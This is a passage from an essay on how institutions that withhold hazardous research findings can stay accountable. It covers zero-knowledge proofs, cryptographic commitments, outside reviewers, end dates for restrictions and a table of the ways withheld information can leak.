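A commitment to the criteria would prevent an institution from rewriting them after seeing an awkward finding, but it wouldn't show that the institution applied them. To show that, the institution needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

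A common illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a friend who can't tell the two colours apart. You want to prove that the balls differ without revealing which is which. Your friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks you whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

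*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) shows how these tools could work in an institution, using the example of American court orders that make technology companies hand over customers' data. Judges often keep these orders secret to avoid alerting suspects, but then the public can't tell whether the police request only what a judge allowed.

In their design, everyone involved posts to a public record whose entries nobody can change or delete. A judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it and the date its secrecy ends. The police post a commitment to their request to the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order. The company posts a commitment to the data it supplies and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered. Anyone can check the proofs without learning the suspect's name. When the secrecy ends,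 the judge can open the first commitment, and the public can read the order and confirm that it is the original.

The courts could also publish statistics without pooling their secret data. Each judge splits a number, such as how many orders they issued, into 12 random-looking shares and sends one to each of 12 appeal courts. The appeal courts jointly compute the national total, and they can learn an individual judge's figure only if all 12 collude. In a simulation with invented data for 1,000 judges, the appeal courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds. A group of laboratories could use the same method to report the total number of findings they had withheld, which would be safer than publishing one small centre's figures.

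A disclosure framework could borrow most of this. Suppose a laboratory using Failure-First's D-Score posts a commitment to a finding's four scores, announces that it is withholding the finding, and proves that the scores add up to at least 10. Readers can confirm that the laboratory followed the scale without seeing any of the scores. The proof hides everything except that the total is at least 10, but that fact, like the announcement, places the finding in the top tier and narrows the possible score patterns from 256 to 15.

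It would be safer for the laboratory to commit to the decision as well as the scores, and prove only that the decision matches the scores under the scale. Readers then learn that it has decided another case correctly, but not what it decided. If the finding never appears, they may guess the decision.

The criteria can also stay hidden. Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, designed a system that lets the public verify that secret records comply with secret rules and prevents anyone from backdating a record. This would address one complaint about the hidden patent list, because officials who broadened an entry after receiving an application would leave a trace.

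If the laboratory posts a new commitment whenever it revises its criteria, the timing still shows readers when the criteria changed. It could instead post one every month, using a new random number even if the criteria are the same, so that readers can't tell which months included a revision.

The existence of a commitment can also be sensitive. Frankle and colleagues note that a gang in an area with little crime might become suspicious if it learned that the local judge had approved any surveillance. They suggest letting judges sign as unnamed members of a larger group. A laboratory working on a single virus would have the same problem, and could post its commitments through a body that represents many laboratories.

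None of this prevents people from lying about what they put in the envelope. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't make the record match events, and that the police and a company could conspire to post nothing or to post a consistent fiction. In a laboratory, the scorers and the people posting the scores may be colleagues, which would make a conspiracy easier. Anyone who kept the secret random numbers from the initial set-up could also forge the type of proof that Frankle and colleagues use. They suggest that several institutions carry out the set-up together, which is safe if at least one of them is honest.

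Even a valid proof that a laboratory followed its disclosure rule doesn't show that the rule was wise. A laboratory could adopt a rule to withhold every finding that embarrassed its director and prove that it had followed it. Kim (2017) makes a similar objection to Kroll and colleagues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that because bias often comes from society rather than the code, fixing constraints in advance or adding random choices can't guarantee its absence.

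The method also needs a rule precise enough for a computer to apply. A proof can verify the sum of four scores, but under the 2026 policy someone must first judge whether an experiment could cause "significant negative societal consequences", and a proof can't check that judgement. Broad criteria like this one reveal the least to an adversary, but they also leave the least for a proof to check.

### Outside reviewers

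Somebody has to look at a hazard to find out whether the fear of it is reasonable. An institution can show the hazard to a few outsiders who promise secrecy, and the outsiders can then tell the public what they think of the institution's decision about what to disclose.

The 2026 policy creates such a body for federally funded research. Scientists who propose potentially dangerous work must send a full assessment of its risks and benefits, and the reviewers normally have 90 days to make a recommendation. They may also randomly audit up to 25 per cent of the statements in which scientists declare that their work falls outside the policy. This lets them find cases that scientists overlooked or concealed, which they would miss if they saw only the cases referred to them.

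The government must publish the members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. These names reveal less about any one proposal than the signatures in Navaie's log, because they belong to a standing body with members from more than a dozen fields. The body's annual public report must leave out sensitive information, so readers will have to trust its summary of the most dangerous cases.

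The policy calls the body independent, but the agencies that fund the research set it up, and its members include government officials. It may be independent of the scientists but not of the government. If the government wanted to protect a favoured project, the public would depend on the members to object.

Good reviewers may also be scarce. Imperiale told the National Academies that few people are qualified to make these decisions, and Tim Stearns, a biologist, thought that relatively few working scientists had enough background. A small field may have to choose between a reviewer who knows both the subject and the researchers and one who knows neither. More reviewers would help catch mistakes, but each one is another person who might leak the information.

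Showing withheld results to a wider circle of scientists raises more difficulties. *Nature* decided in 2012 that, as a general policy, it would not remove key findings from papers or send them only to selected readers. Its editor, Philip Campbell, asked who would hold the data, who would decide which scientists could see it, and how a university could keep it confidential. An institution that wants outside reviewers has to answer the same questions, though they are easier to answer for ten people than for every laboratory that studies influenza.

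### Dates when restrictions end

A restriction with an end date limits how long outsiders have to take an institution's decision on trust. Imperiale suggested slowing access to dangerous information "temporarily" so that defenders could get ahead before everyone could read it. When the restriction ends, the public can read the finding and judge whether the institution was right to withhold it.

An end date for secrecy works only if somebody acts on it. Frankle and colleagues cite Stephen Smith, a federal judge, who observed that courts often forget about their sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. People can't remind a court about an order they don't know exists. Their design therefore requires judges to post the end date even if they post nothing else about the case.

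Releasing an old finding can expose newer ones. Suppose a laboratory withholds a finding in 2026 and later publishes it with the scores and reasons behind that decision. Readers learn what worried the reviewers and can look for the same features in work the laboratory is still withholding. The laboratory could publish the finding without the reasons, but then outsiders couldn't judge whether the decision was sound.

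An automatic release also happens whether or not the danger has passed. An institution can review each restriction instead, as Navaie proposes, but extending one then signals that the danger continues. Reviews can even undo the effect of random withholding. If the laboratory with 118 withheld findings reviews them after five years and releases the 98 decoys, everyone will know that the remaining 20 are hazardous. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to keep withholding harmless research for as long as the hazards last.

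Revising the criteria on fixed dates is safer. The 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years, so a revision made on schedule reveals little about new discoveries, although an early one might reveal more.

### Which design helps with which leak

None of these designs reduces all five kinds of leak, and some of them interfere with one another:

| What an adversary might learn | Designs that help | What can still reveal it |
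|---|---|---|
| Existence: that there is a hazard | Random withholding; proofs that hide the decision | Repeated refusals on related items; a commitment from a small institution |
| Location: where the hazard is | Broad criteria; a hidden list | A named example; a query that confirms a guess |
| Ranking: which hazard is worse | The same review period for every restriction | An extension |
| Threshold: how much danger the institution accepts | A hidden rule with a proof of compliance | A proof that states the limit; reasons published with an old finding |
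| Oversight: what the authors have missed | Broad criteria; outside reviewers who report gaps privately | An approval for something dangerous |
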